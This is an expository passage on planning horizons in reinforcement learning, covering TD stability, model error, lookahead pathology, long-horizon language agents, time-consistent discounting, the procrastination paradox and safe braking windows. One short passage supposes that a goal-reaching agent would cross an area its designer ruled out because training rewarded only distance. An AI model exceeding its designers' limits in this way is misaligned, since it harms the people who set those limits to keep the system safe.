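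A program with one weight w shows the problem. It represents the values of two states as w and 2w. The first state leads to the second and all rewards are 0, so the correct w is 0. If the program updates only on the step from the first state to the second, each update adds α(2γw − w) to w. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, this multiplies w by 1.08. Starting from 1, the weight reaches 47 after 50 updates and keeps growing.

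De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by learning a separate estimate Vʰ of the rewards in the next h steps, for every h up to the window H:

$$V^{h}(s) \leftarrow V^{h}(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V^{h-1}(s') - V^{h}(s)\,\big], \qquad V^{0} = 0$$

The estimate for zero steps is right from the start. The one-step estimate has only the immediate reward as its target, so it settles. The two-step estimate then has a stable target and settles too, and so on up to H, because no estimate is its own target. In the example, if each horizon has its own weight, starting at 1, the one-step weight shrinks by a tenth with every update. The two-step weight rises to 1.18 while the one-step weight is still wrong, but is down to 0.06 after 50 updates.

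De Asis and colleagues tested the method on Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem famous for making ordinary TD learning diverge. With a horizon of 100, the weights at first grew and then converged to the correct values. This happened consistently over 1,000 runs.

To choose actions, the agent learns a value for each action and replaces Vʰ⁻¹(s′) with the value of the best action in s′ with h − 1 steps left. This is backward induction using experience instead of a model. An agent that always acts on its H-step values is a receding-horizon planner. Learning these values takes H updates at every step. If the agent only has to predict rewards under a fixed policy, it can learn every tenth horizon and add up ten rewards at a time, which reduces the work for H = 100 from 100 operations to 19. An agent that chooses its own actions can't do this without approximations, because it needs to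 know the best action at every horizon in between.

Even when learning is stable, a shorter horizon can work better. De Asis and colleagues built a maze in which a random move replaces the agent's choice 75% of the time and every step gives a reward of −1. The exit is 14 steps from the start, and even the best policy needs about 62 steps on average. Over the first 100 episodes, agents with a horizon of 16 did considerably better than those with 32 or 48. Agents with a horizon of 8 did badly, which makes sense because they can't reach the exit from the start within 8 steps, so every action there appears to give the same total reward of −8. The longer horizons add rewards that depend mostly on chance, and this noise slows learning. The experiment measures only early progress, so it doesn't show that a horizon of 16 would still be best after much more training.

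### Overfitting to an estimated model

A longer window can turn a good decision into a bad one. The owner of the machine from the discussion of settling times can sell it now for 1 or collect a rent of 0.12 at every later step. Suppose that the machine also has a 20% chance of breaking down permanently at each step, and that the owner doesn't know this. The owner has watched similar machines for a total of five steps without seeing a breakdown, which happens 33% of the time, and so assumes that they never break down.

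Without discounting, the owner sells the machine with a window of nine steps or fewer and keeps it with a longer one. But the true expected rent is only 0.48, so selling is right, and an owner with the correct model would sell with any window. The short window does better here only because it counts less of the mistakenly forecast rent. If the machine really never broke down, an owner with a short window would lose money by selling it.

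Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, put both kinds of loss into one bound. The agent's true discount factor is γₑ, but it plans with a smaller one, γ. It knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and has observed the result of each action in each state n times. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss compared with the best policy is at most

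$$\frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_e)(1-\gamma)} \;+\; \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,S A\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which falls to zero when γ reaches γₑ. The second is the loss from planning with an estimated model. It includes |Π_γ|, the number of policies that could be optimal at discount factor γ for some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, if there are no ties, the only such policy takes the highest immediate reward in each state. The number never falls as γ rises, and except in trivial cases it eventually reaches at least A^(S−2). With ten states and two actions, that minimum is 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The more policies could be optimal, the more likely it is that a bad one looks best by luck. This is a form of overfitting, like a complicated curve fitting the noise in a small sample.

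The table shows the bound for ten states, two actions, γₑ = 0.99, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, allowing for all 1,024 policies throughout.

| Discount factor used for planning | Loss from short-sightedness | Loss from estimation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.0 | 0.1 | 98.1 |
| 0.9 | 90.0 | 1.7 | 91.7 |
| 0.95 | 80.0 | 6.6 | 86.6 |
| 0.97 | 66.7 | 18.3 | 85.0 |
| 0.98 | 50.0 | 41.3 | 91.3 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 165.0 | 165.0 |

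An intermediate value comes out best, but the bound is too loose to use for choosing one. Even after two million observations, it guarantees only that the loss is at most 85, in a problem where no agent can collect more than 100.

The experiments are more convincing. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions. For each one, they estimated models from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions, planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and evaluated the resulting policies using a discount factor of 0.99. The planning discount factor that gave the lowest loss averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. In these MDPs each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so the effects of a choice probably fade quickly and short-sightedness does little harm. It would do far more harm in a problem like the billion-to-one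 lottery, where only a very patient agent ever buys a ticket.

They found the same pattern in a planner that had an accurate simulator but could only run it a limited number of times. On RockSample, a standard test problem for planning under uncertainty, an intermediate depth earned the most reward, and the best depth grew as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000. A designer can also choose the planning discount factor by cross-validation, planning on one part of the data and checking the policy on the rest. In their tests, this did nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor at every amount of data.

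### How one-step errors build up

The estimation loss has (1 − γ)² in its denominator, so it can be 100 times as large at γ = 0.99 as at 0.9. In Jiang and colleagues' proof, one factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because an error in the transition probabilities affects the estimated value of a future worth up to 1/(1 − γ). The other arises because the plan uses those probabilities at every step, so the errors can add up.

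The forecast of where the agent will be gets worse in a similar way. Suppose the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most 1%, meaning that the predicted and actual next states can match at least 99% of the time. After k steps, the forecast can be off by up to 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is about 10% after 10 steps and 63% after 100. These are worst cases. In a system that tends to return to the same state, old errors die out instead of accumulating. Replanning also limits forecasting errors, because they then build up only over the window, not the whole run.

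### When the agent can't see the whole state

Lefebvre and Durand (2025) argue in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that short horizons become more attractive when an agent can't be sure which state it is in, as with a robot that has a noisy camera. Their bound on the loss from planning over a short horizon depends on how much the agent's actions can change what happens next and on how much the value differs between states. If actions have no effect on the next state, looking one step ahead is enough. Partial observability reduces the agent's measurable influence, because two actions that lead to different states may lead to the same observation. It usually reduces the differences in value as well, though Lefebvre and Durand found exceptions at high discount factors.

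One experiment used 10,000 random MDPs, with their ten states merged into eight, six, four, two or one observation. As the discount factor rose, the best policy eventually stopped changing, and this tended to happen at a lower discount factor when there were fewer observations. With only one observation, the best policy stayed the same from a discount factor of 0 upwards.

They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, 0.98 did best. With moderate noise, a lower discount factor could do better, and with heavy noise none of them worked. This is one task with ten trained agents per setting, so it illustrates the idea more than it establishes it. In the random MDPs, the agent also acts only on its latest observation. An agent with memory could spend a few steps finding out where it is, and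 that would help only within a longer window.

### Deeper search that plays worse

In a board game the rules are known, so the model has no errors, but the planner still has to estimate how good the positions at the end of its window are. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) describes an infinite class of games in which searching deeper makes the decision "more and more random".

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every position offers two moves, and 62% of positions at each level are wins for the player to move (the share that stays the same from one level to the next). The positions where the search stops have independent values, and the program evaluates 10% of them wrongly, whatever the depth. It then works backwards, counting a position as won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent.

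| Moves searched ahead | Chance of misjudging the current position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 6 | 25% |

A position is lost only if both moves lead to positions the opponent wins. If the program misjudges either of them, it wrongly rates a losing move as a winning one. Repeatedly choosing the option that looks best favours options the program has overrated.

This is consistent with the turnpike proof, in which backward induction never increases the largest error. Here the largest error is already as big as it can be, since the program scores a win as a loss, and searching deeper makes such errors more frequent, not larger. The doubling system behaved the opposite way because a wrong terminal cost mattered less the further away it was.

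Chess programs nevertheless improved greatly by searching deeper. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, identified three conditions that make the problem worse: many moves per position, little similarity between the values of neighbouring positions, and an evaluation with only a few possible scores (recounted in Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022, *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*). In most real games neighbouring positions have similar values, so the independence assumed in the table does not hold. Even so, Nau and colleagues found the effect in certain parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

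Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether larger searches can lead to worse decisions in Monte-Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaGo, which grows its search tree gradually and averages the results. They generated artificial games and controlled how often a move other than the best one loses a won position. When every such move did, larger searches made worse decisions under every setting they tried, but the effect almost vanished when only half did. The method is known to find the best move eventually, so the decline affects only limited searches, which include all searches run in practice.

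The effect also occurs without an opponent. According to *Thinking Too Much*, it is a practical problem in pathfinding, where a program looks a few steps ahead and estimates the remaining distance. One study found that never overestimating this distance prevents the problem, but another found the opposite in a sliding-tile puzzle.

### Language models on long tasks

Developers now train language models to carry out many-step tasks, such as fixing software from a command line. In this field, "horizon" usually means the length of the task, not a planning window. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) also distinguishes task length from the amount of text the model can read at once, since the software around the model can summarise or discard earlier steps.

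*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes the usual training set-up, which gives a reward only at the end of a task and uses a discount factor of 1. Distant rewards therefore count in full, but agents seldom earn them on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 59% of five-step tasks and 12% of twenty-step tasks. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) reports that over 73% of attempts at simulated household tasks gave a small model no learning signal. Between 39% and 47% of attempts reached at least one intermediate milestone but earned the same zero reward as complete failures. Using milestones in training improved success by 26% to 74% relative to the standard method, with larger gains on longer tasks.

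Training on longer examples can also teach an agent to carry on for too long. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares command-line agents trained on examples with maximum lengths of 4K, 8K, 12K and 16K. The 4K agent gave up too early, while the 16K agent was the best at recovering from setbacks. But on tasks that the 8K agent could already solve, the 16K agent often produced a working script and then broke it while fixing a small formatting problem. On one such task it succeeded in three of eight attempts, against five of eight for the 8K agent, though that difference could easily be chance. A limit of about 12K gave the best balance between giving up too early and carrying on too long.

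An agent may take more turns without having learned to persist. In one training run in *T1* (2026), 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary of the agent's earlier work failed because of a wrong setting. The agents forgot what they had done and repeated it, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. Penalising the extra turns would not have fixed the failed summaries that led to them.

### Training on nearby goals and reaching distant ones

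If learning from long tasks takes a lot of resources, it would be useful to train an agent on short tasks and have it succeed at long ones. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) calls this horizon generalisation and studies it in agents that are given a goal to reach, such as a place in a maze.

Their main idea is planning invariance, which means that a policy takes the same action whether it is told to reach a distant goal or a waypoint on the best route there. For example, someone whose best route to the station crosses a bridge sets off in the same direction whether told to go to the station or the bridge. Breaking the journey into stages then brings no advantage.

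The argument that this leads to horizon generalisation repeatedly doubles the distance over which a policy is optimal. Suppose a policy acts optimally whenever the goal is less than 10 metres away, from every starting point. A goal less than 20 metres away has a waypoint halfway along the best route, less than 10 metres from the start. The policy heads for that waypoint optimally, and planning invariance means that it takes the same action when given the more distant goal. It is therefore optimal for goals up to 20 metres away, and by the same argument up to 40, 80 and any greater distance.

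To obtain such a policy, Myers and colleagues have the agent learn distances that obey the triangle inequality, so that going from A to C is never longer than going by way of B. The distance from A to B may differ from the distance back, for example when B is uphill from A. They prove that a policy can be planning-invariant if it always takes the action that minimises such a distance and is optimal at short range everywhere. A policy that acts at random is also planning-invariant, because it ignores the goal, but it does not generalise.

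Real agents succeed less often each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues measure the share of success that remains after each doubling. The table shows their results for a simulated four-legged robot in a winding maze and a simulated humanoid, both trained on goals within 10 metres.

| Robot | Distance doubles from | Share of success kept, with the triangle inequality built in | Share kept by a standard network |
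|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | 5 to 10 m | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four-legged | 15 to 30 m | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Four-legged | 25 to 50 m | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Humanoid | 5 to 10 m | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Humanoid | 15 to 30 m | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Humanoid | 25 to 50 m | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Building in the triangle inequality helps a lot in the maze and a little with the humanoid. In a simpler navigation task, the methods that were most planning-invariant also generalised best, apart from the random policy.

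Myers and colleagues point out that if the share kept at each doubling of distance is always at least one half, the success rate added up over all distances is infinite. But the success rate can still fall quickly. If the share is exactly one half, the success rate at eight times the original distance is only 12.5% of what it was. The table also shows that the share varies and falls well below one half between 25 and 50 metres.

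These results concern competence, not safety, because a run counts as a success if the agent reaches its goal, whatever it passes through on the way. If the shortest route to a distant goal crosses an area the designer has ruled out, and training penalised only distance, an agent that generalises perfectly will always take that route.

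## What does an agent do when its window lengthens as it ages?

Most of the agents discussed so far look the same distance ahead throughout their lives. An agent can also look further ahead as it ages, and its behavior then depends on how its designer makes the window grow. Even when two agents' windows grow about equally fast, one agent may postpone a task forever while the other does it almost at once.

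The voucher holder with a sliding window of two or more days never acts, even if the window grows by a day every day. In Hutter's original version of the example, each value comes one day later than in the version used earlier. An agent that first acts on day k receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k, which is 0 on day 1, 1/2 on day 2 and 2/3 on day 3.

Hutter recommends a different way of looking further ahead, with weights that shrink roughly as the inverse square of the date. Suppose the agent multiplies a reward on day k by 1/(k(k + 1)), so that the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. Acting on day 2 earns 1/2, which has a weighted value of 1/2 × 1/6, or about 0.083. Acting on day 3 earns 2/3, which has a weighted value of 2/3 × 1/12, or about 0.056. Later days are worth even less, so the agent acts on day 2.

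This agent also looks further ahead every day. Its weights from day k onwards add up to 1/k, and those from day 2k onwards add up to half as much, so its effective horizon on day k is exactly k days. Suppose it receives a new voucher at age 100 that is worth 1/2 the next day, 2/3 the day after, and so on. It waits 7 days and collects 0.875. If it receives the same voucher at age 10,000, it waits 70 days and collects 0.986. The agent waits longer as it ages, but it always collects eventually.

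### Why some agents change their minds

The agent with quadratic weights is time-consistent, which means that it later still wants to carry out the plan it made earlier. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, work out exactly which weights have this property. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent on day k gives to a reward on day t. The agent is time-consistent in every possible environment if and only if, for every k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

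$$d(k,t) = \alpha_k\, d(1,t) \quad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

As the agent ages, it may scale all its weights by the same factor, but it may not change the weight of one future date relative to another.

Scaling every weight by the same positive number never changes which plan is best, so the condition is sufficient. To see why it is also necessary, suppose that on day 1 an agent gives day 10 twice the weight of day 11, but on day 5 it gives them equal weight. It can have a reward of 1 on day 10 or 1.5 on day 11. On day 1 it prefers the earlier reward, by 2 to 1.5, but on day 5 it prefers the later one, by 1.5 to 1.

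The two-day planner breaks the condition every day. On day 1 it gives day 2 a weight of 1 and day 3 a weight of 0, but on day 2 it gives both days a weight of 1.

If the weights depend only on the delay, a constant discount factor is the only consistent choice, as Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s. A reward that is d + 1 days away today will be d days away tomorrow, so consistency requires the ratio of the weights for d and d + 1 to be the same for every d. People often don't behave this way. Many would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather take the $100 immediately than wait a day for the $110. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward d days away by 1 + κd for some number κ, reproduces this reversal. With κ = 1, the $110 is worth 3.44 and the $100 is worth 3.23 at first, but after 30 days the $110 is worth 55 and the $100 is worth 100.

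An agent whose horizon grows can be consistent only if it weights rewards by their date instead of their delay. Hutter points out that a designer can't consistently raise an ordinary discount factor as the agent ages. Suppose that on day k an agent uses the discount factor 1 − 1/(2k²), which gives it an effective horizon of about 1.4k² days. In the voucher example, waiting one more day is better than acting whenever the discount factor exceeds 1 − 1/k², so this agent never acts. Another agent gives day k a fixed weight of 1/(k ln² k), starting from day 2. Its effective horizon also grows roughly as k², but it acts on day 2.

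Small inconsistencies do little damage. Lattimore and Hutter measure the change from one day's weights to the next by adding up the differences over all later dates. They prove that if these changes are small in total, an agent loses little by changing its mind, judged by its original weights. Rounding a discount factor or ignoring everything beyond a distant enough date therefore does little harm. With a discount factor of 0.95, even a two-day planner acts on day 5 in the voucher example, as it would with no window. Lattimore and Hutter also note that programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead seldom have serious trouble of this kind, presumably because few games reward endless waiting.

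### Planning around a future change of mind

An agent that knows it will change its mind can plan for that. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent on each day as a separate player with its own weights. Each player chooses only that day's action and foresees what the later players will do.

In one example, an agent can take a reward of 4 on day 1, or take 1 on day 1 and then choose between 3 on day 2, or 1 on day 2 and 3 on day 3. On day 1 it gives the three days weights of 2, 1 and 2, so the three options are worth 8, 5 and 9. A naive agent takes the 1 on day 1, planning to follow the third option. But on day 2 it gives days 2 and 3 weights of 3 and 1, so it takes the 3 that day and ends up with the option it had valued at 5. An agent that foresees this switch takes the 4 on day 1.

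The same reasoning solves the problem for the two-day planner in the voucher example from day 2 onwards, when the voucher is worth something. If the planner expects to act on every odd day, it waits on day 2, because the 2/3 on day 3 falls within its window. It acts on day 3, because its next chosen day, day 5, is outside the window. The only other stable arrangement is to act on every even day. On day 2, the agent prefers the odd days, which give it 2/3 instead of 1/2.

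With a window of H days, the days on which the agent would act must be H days apart, which allows H arrangements. The best arrangement for the agent on day 2 has it act on day H + 1, for a reward of H/(H + 1). The agent earns 0.91 with a ten-day window and 0.99 with a hundred-day window, so a longer window helps again.

Every environment has at least one such arrangement, provided that rewards far in the future carry little total weight. But there may be several, which can give different rewards, and the theory doesn't determine which one the players will follow. Lattimore and Hutter take this as another reason to give an agent consistent weights from the start.

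### What changes with age

Hutter compares several kinds of weights. The last two columns give approximate effective horizons in days, with an end date of 10,000, a discount factor of 0.95 and ε = 1/2.

| Weights | Weight of date k | Effective horizon at age k | At age 100 | At age 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date m | 1 up to m, then 0 | (m − k + 1)/2 | 4,950 | 4,500 |
| Constant discount factor | γᵏ | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | 14 | 14 |
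| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | k | 100 | 1,000 |
| Power | 1/k^(1+ε) | about (2^(1/ε) − 1)k | 300 | 3,000 |
| Nearly harmonic | 1/(k ln² k) | about k² | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

All five are time-consistent, but with the last three an agent's conduct changes as it gets older. Suppose an agent gives date t a weight of t⁻ᵖ, and at age t it can have 1 now or R after d more days. It prefers to wait if R(t + d)⁻ᵖ is more than t⁻ᵖ. Taking the p-th root and rearranging gives

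$$t > \frac{d}{R^{1/p}-1}$$

With R = 4 and p = 2, the right-hand side is simply d. The agent turns down 100-day projects until it is 100 days old and accepts every such project after that. It starts accepting 1,000-day projects at an age of 1,000 days. If a project pays only 1.21 times as much as the immediate reward, the agent's age must be ten times the project's length before it accepts. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 accepts a fourfold return that takes 27 days or fewer and rejects one that takes 28 or more, at any age.

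The ageing agent never revises its values. On its first day, it already plans to reject 100-day projects for the next 99 days and accept them after that. Anyone who knows the weights can predict when the change will happen.

The agent also becomes more willing to experiment. Hutter recalls a known result about bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines whose payouts it doesn't know. With any fixed discount factor, even an agent that reasons perfectly from what it has seen can settle on the worse machine for good. Suppose machine A always pays 0.5, while machine B has a 3% chance of paying 1 every time and a 97% chance of never paying. One try reveals which kind of machine B is. At a discount factor of 0.95, trying B is worthwhile only if the chance that it pays is above 4.8%, so the agent never tries it.

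An agent with quadratic weights does try B. From age 32, trying B is worth more than sticking to A forever, but the agent would gain even more by waiting, because the weight of the payout it risks falls faster than the weight of the whole future. The best day to try B is day 63, and the agent tries it then because its preferences are time-consistent.

### The long-run average

An ageing agent's goal can also approach the long-run average reward. Hutter compares this average with the discounted sum of rewards from day k onwards, divided by the total weight on those days so that a constant reward of 1 always has a value of 1. The discount weights must have a finite total and never rise. If the average converges as the run gets longer, and the discounted value converges as the agent ages, both converge to the same number, whatever the rewards are.

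The average reward can settle even when the discounted value does not. If the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the long-run average is 1/2, but at a discount factor of 0.9 the discounted value alternates between 0.53 and 0.47. If the runs get longer (one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on), the average still settles at 1/2, but the discounted value eventually swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 because a single run fills the agent's effective horizon. With quadratic weights, the value settles at 1/2 in both cases.

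Hutter proves that if the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, the discounted value settles whenever the average does. When the average settles, each run must become short compared with the time already passed, so a horizon proportional to age covers more and more runs, and their ups and downs cancel out. If the horizon grows no faster than in proportion to age, the reverse holds, and the average settles whenever the discounted value does. (Strictly, the theorems use a quantity closely related to the effective horizon.) With nearly harmonic weights, the horizon grows too fast for the reverse to hold, so in the earlier example of runs that double in length, the discounted value settles at 1/2 although the average never settles.

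Quadratic weights meet both conditions. If the long-run average exists, an old agent with these weights values its future at close to that average. But unlike an agent that maximises the average, it still loses some value from a delay, whatever its age.

### Simulated agents

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested several kinds of discounting in AIXIjs, a program that simulates learning agents in a web browser. The agent starts at the beginning of a six-step loop. At each step it can collect a reward of 4 and return to the start, or move one step along the loop for no reward. Completing the loop earns 1,000. The agent knows all the rules, so it only has to plan, which it does by sampling possible futures up to seven or ten steps ahead. Over 200 steps, going round the loop every time earns 33,000, while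 always taking the small reward earns 792.

Agents with a constant discount factor took the small reward when the factor was 0.4 or below and went round the loop when it was 0.6 or above. At 0.5 the agent switched erratically between the two, but none of these agents departed from its earlier plan. By exact calculation, the change from the small reward to the loop should come at about 0.36, so this result is roughly right, and the sampling probably explains the difference.

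One hyperbolic agent, with κ = 1.8, planned at each of the 200 steps to take the small reward once more and then go round the loop. It never started the loop, and it finished with a total reward of 792. Lamont and colleagues describe it as eternally procrastinating.

However, the paper's own formula implies that κ = 1.8 should not have this effect. Over ten steps, setting off at once is worth 101 and setting off one step later is worth 90. The formula also makes an agent more short-sighted as κ rises, but the simulated agents were short-sighted up to 1.8 and far-sighted above it. An exact planner procrastinates at κ = 10, where setting off at once is worth 19.8, setting off after one more small reward 20.5, and never setting off 5.1. Hyperbolic discounting can therefore produce the behaviour the paper reports, but not at κ = 1.8.

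The simulation of a growing horizon has a similar problem. An agent with power weights of t^(−1.01) took the small reward for about 100 steps, alternated for a while, and then went round the loop every time, earning 15,412 in total. Lamont and colleagues attribute the late switch to the growing horizon. But with these weights, the first 1,000 is worth 164 on day 1, compared with about 10 for the six small rewards the agent would give up, so an exact planner would set off immediately. The exponent would have to be about 100 for the switch to come at around age 100. The late switch must therefore come from the approximate search or some other feature of the program. This simulation doesn't support the case for such switches, which rests on the arithmetic of the 100-day project.

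### How fast should the horizon grow?

If the designer knows when the agent will stop, it makes sense to count every reward equally up to that date. Usually the designer doesn't know, because how long people keep a system running depends on how well it performs. A constant discount factor suits an agent with a constant risk of breaking down, but it fixes a time scale in advance, and some tasks need a longer one. Hutter remarks that looking five steps ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

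If the weights make the horizon proportional to age, the designer doesn't have to choose a time scale. The weights still limit how far ahead a young agent looks, and the designer has to choose the proportion.

A more extreme proposal gives date k a weight of 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the number k. A number with a short description keeps a substantial weight however large it is, so day 10^1000 counts for more than most days around 10^100. The effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. A designer can make the agent less patient by scaling down the later rewards. But no program can compute these weights in general, and because they rise and fall from one date to the next, Hutter's theorems about the average don't apply to them.

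An agent that does without weights and instead chooses an action that is best for arbitrarily distant end dates may never earn anything. At least one such action exists if there are finitely many actions. Suppose that s days of work in a row entitle an agent to s² days of holiday, and that it earns 1 for each day of holiday and nothing for work. An agent with 110 days to live works for 10 days and takes the other 100 off. One with 1,001,000 days works for the first 1,000. As the end date moves further away, the agent works for longer before its holiday, so an agent with no end date works every day and earns nothing.

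Choosing a very distant end date hardly helps. With 2^65536 days to live, the agent works for about 2^32768 days before its first day off. An agent with quadratic weights that considers only its first holiday works for two days and then takes four off.

### The procrastination paradox

In the voucher and holiday examples, the agent gains something by waiting, at least according to its plan. But an agent can also postpone a task forever when waiting brings no benefit, because it trusts its later reasoning too much.

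Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent whose only goal is to have a certain button pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. The agent reasons that if it doesn't press now, at the next step it will either press or have found a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so there is no need to press it now. The same argument works at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

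This agent's values are consistent. It always prefers pressing once, at any time, to never pressing. The failure comes from how it uses proofs. In the formal version, the agent presses by default and does something else only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. To prove this about waiting, it must assume that whatever its later self proves is true.

A consistent mathematical theory that includes basic arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. If it could, it would prove that it never proves 0 = 1, and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. By Löb's theorem, which is stronger, a theory that proves "if this theory proves S, then S is true" for some statement S also proves S. An agent that trusts its own proofs in this way can therefore prove that waiting is fine without any evidence that it will ever press the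 button.

Without this assumption, the agent can't prove that waiting is as good as pressing, so it presses. But it also can't approve a harmless change to its own program if the new version relies on proofs in the same theory. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution has to remove the obstacle without bringing back the paradox.

One partial solution uses a ladder of theories, each of which proves that the theories below it are reliable. An agent on rung 7 can trust a successor on rung 6, which can trust one on rung 5. After seven changes, the agent reaches the bottom rung and can't justify another change.

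Another solution allows an endless series of successors but limits the trust between them. Fallenstein and Soares describe an infinite sequence of theories in which each trusts the next only about statements that a finite observation would refute if they were false. "The agent never destroys the world" qualifies, because if it is false, the agent destroys the world on some definite day. The restriction excludes "Someone will eventually press the button", since no finite wait can refute it. If the agent discounts its rewards, it can also express "this action is at least as good as the default" as a statement of the permitted kind, under some conditions on how the rewards are computed.

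*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a countdown whose starting number nobody knows. Each agent has a symbol κ for its place in the sequence, and a rule sets its κ to one more than its successor's. Any finite number of these rules can hold together, because the first κ can be as large as needed. But ordinary whole numbers can't satisfy the rules for an endless sequence of agents, because a countdown from any whole number eventually ends.

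### Can the agents avoid the paradox without proofs?

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the paradox by itself. Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox affects a system by Paul Christiano and others that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It also appears with reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program consults the oracle.

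Suppose there is one agent for each day, and each agent asks the oracle how likely it is that a later agent will press the button. If the probability is below 1, the agent presses. If it is 1, the agent gains nothing by pressing, so it may press or not.

The oracle has to answer 1 every time. If the probability of a press from day 5 onwards were below 1, the probability of a press from day 6 onwards would be below 1 too. The agent on day 5 would then certainly press, which contradicts the assumption. But no particular agent has to press. The oracle can answer 1 every day while every agent waits, and no agent ever sees anything that conflicts with the answer it receives.

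A common reply is that the reasoning is an induction without a starting point. Each agent's confidence rests on the next agent's confidence, and nobody's rests on an actual press. The solution is to make the order of successors well-founded, meaning that no chain of them can continue forever. For example, an agent with the number 0 could be required to press, while any other agent that waits must give its successor a smaller whole number than its own. If the first agent has the number 10, someone presses by the eleventh step. A fixed end date works the same way. A sliding window fails in the voucher example because it restarts the count every day.

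The drawback is that a countdown eventually ends, while the aim was an agent that could keep approving improved versions of itself indefinitely. Some people also doubt that the paradox matters, since no real agent has infinitely many steps. Those who study it reply that anyone can see the button has to be pressed at some point, so a method of reasoning that misses this has left out something important.

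Discounting removes the incentive to wait. If a press is worth 1 now and 0.99 at the next step, the argument for waiting shows only that waiting is worth at least 0.99, which doesn't justify waiting. A 1% chance that the agent breaks down before the next step has the same effect. But an agent that discounts this way also considers a civilisation that flourishes for a very long time and then dies out almost as good as one that lasts for ever, and not everyone accepts that.

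Researchers have more recently studied whether agents that don't rely on proofs can trust their successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. They study versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making any observations. The Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but the oracle example shows that avoiding the obstacle doesn't guarantee that anyone presses the button.

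## Does a plan that is safe within its window leave the agent safe afterwards?

A car is driving at its top speed of 10 m/s towards a wall 12 m away. It can brake at up to 5 m/s² and replans every 0.5 s. Its planner looks 1 s ahead, rejects any plan that hits the wall within that time, and otherwise keeps the car at top speed for as long as it can. Cruising for 1 s would leave the car 2 m from the wall, so the planner accepts that plan.

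Half a second later the wall is 7 m away. Stopping from 10 m/s takes 2 s and 10 m, so the car will hit the wall whatever it does. The planner detects this only now, because even under full braking the car would travel 7.5 m in the next second. If it brakes fully, it hits the wall at about 5.5 m/s. The model was correct and the plan was safe within its window, but the plan's first step led to a state with no safe continuation.

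### How long a window the car needs

A window as long as the stopping time is still too short. Suppose the planner looks 2 s ahead and the wall is 14.5 m away. Cruising for 0.5 s and then braking fully for 1.5 s covers 14.4 m, so the planner accepts the plan. After that first 0.5 s, the wall is 9.5 m away, but the car needs 10 m to stop.

A window of 2.5 s is enough to ensure that the planner always has at least one safe plan to choose. When the car replans after 0.5 s, the old plan still has 2 s to run, and the planner has already checked that stretch of road. If the car brakes fully, it stops within those 2 s and travels no further than it would under any other plan, so it stops within the stretch already checked. It can then stand still safely for any length of time.

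Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Trajectory Synthesis for Autonomous Driving in Unforeseen Environments*, prove the general rule that, when obstacles are fixed, the window must be at least as long as the longest stopping time plus one replanning interval. The sensors must cover one more interval, because the car keeps moving while it computes the next plan. In their case the sensors must reach 30 m, the distance the car travels in 3 s at top speed. This is cautious, because a braking car covers less ground than a cruising one.

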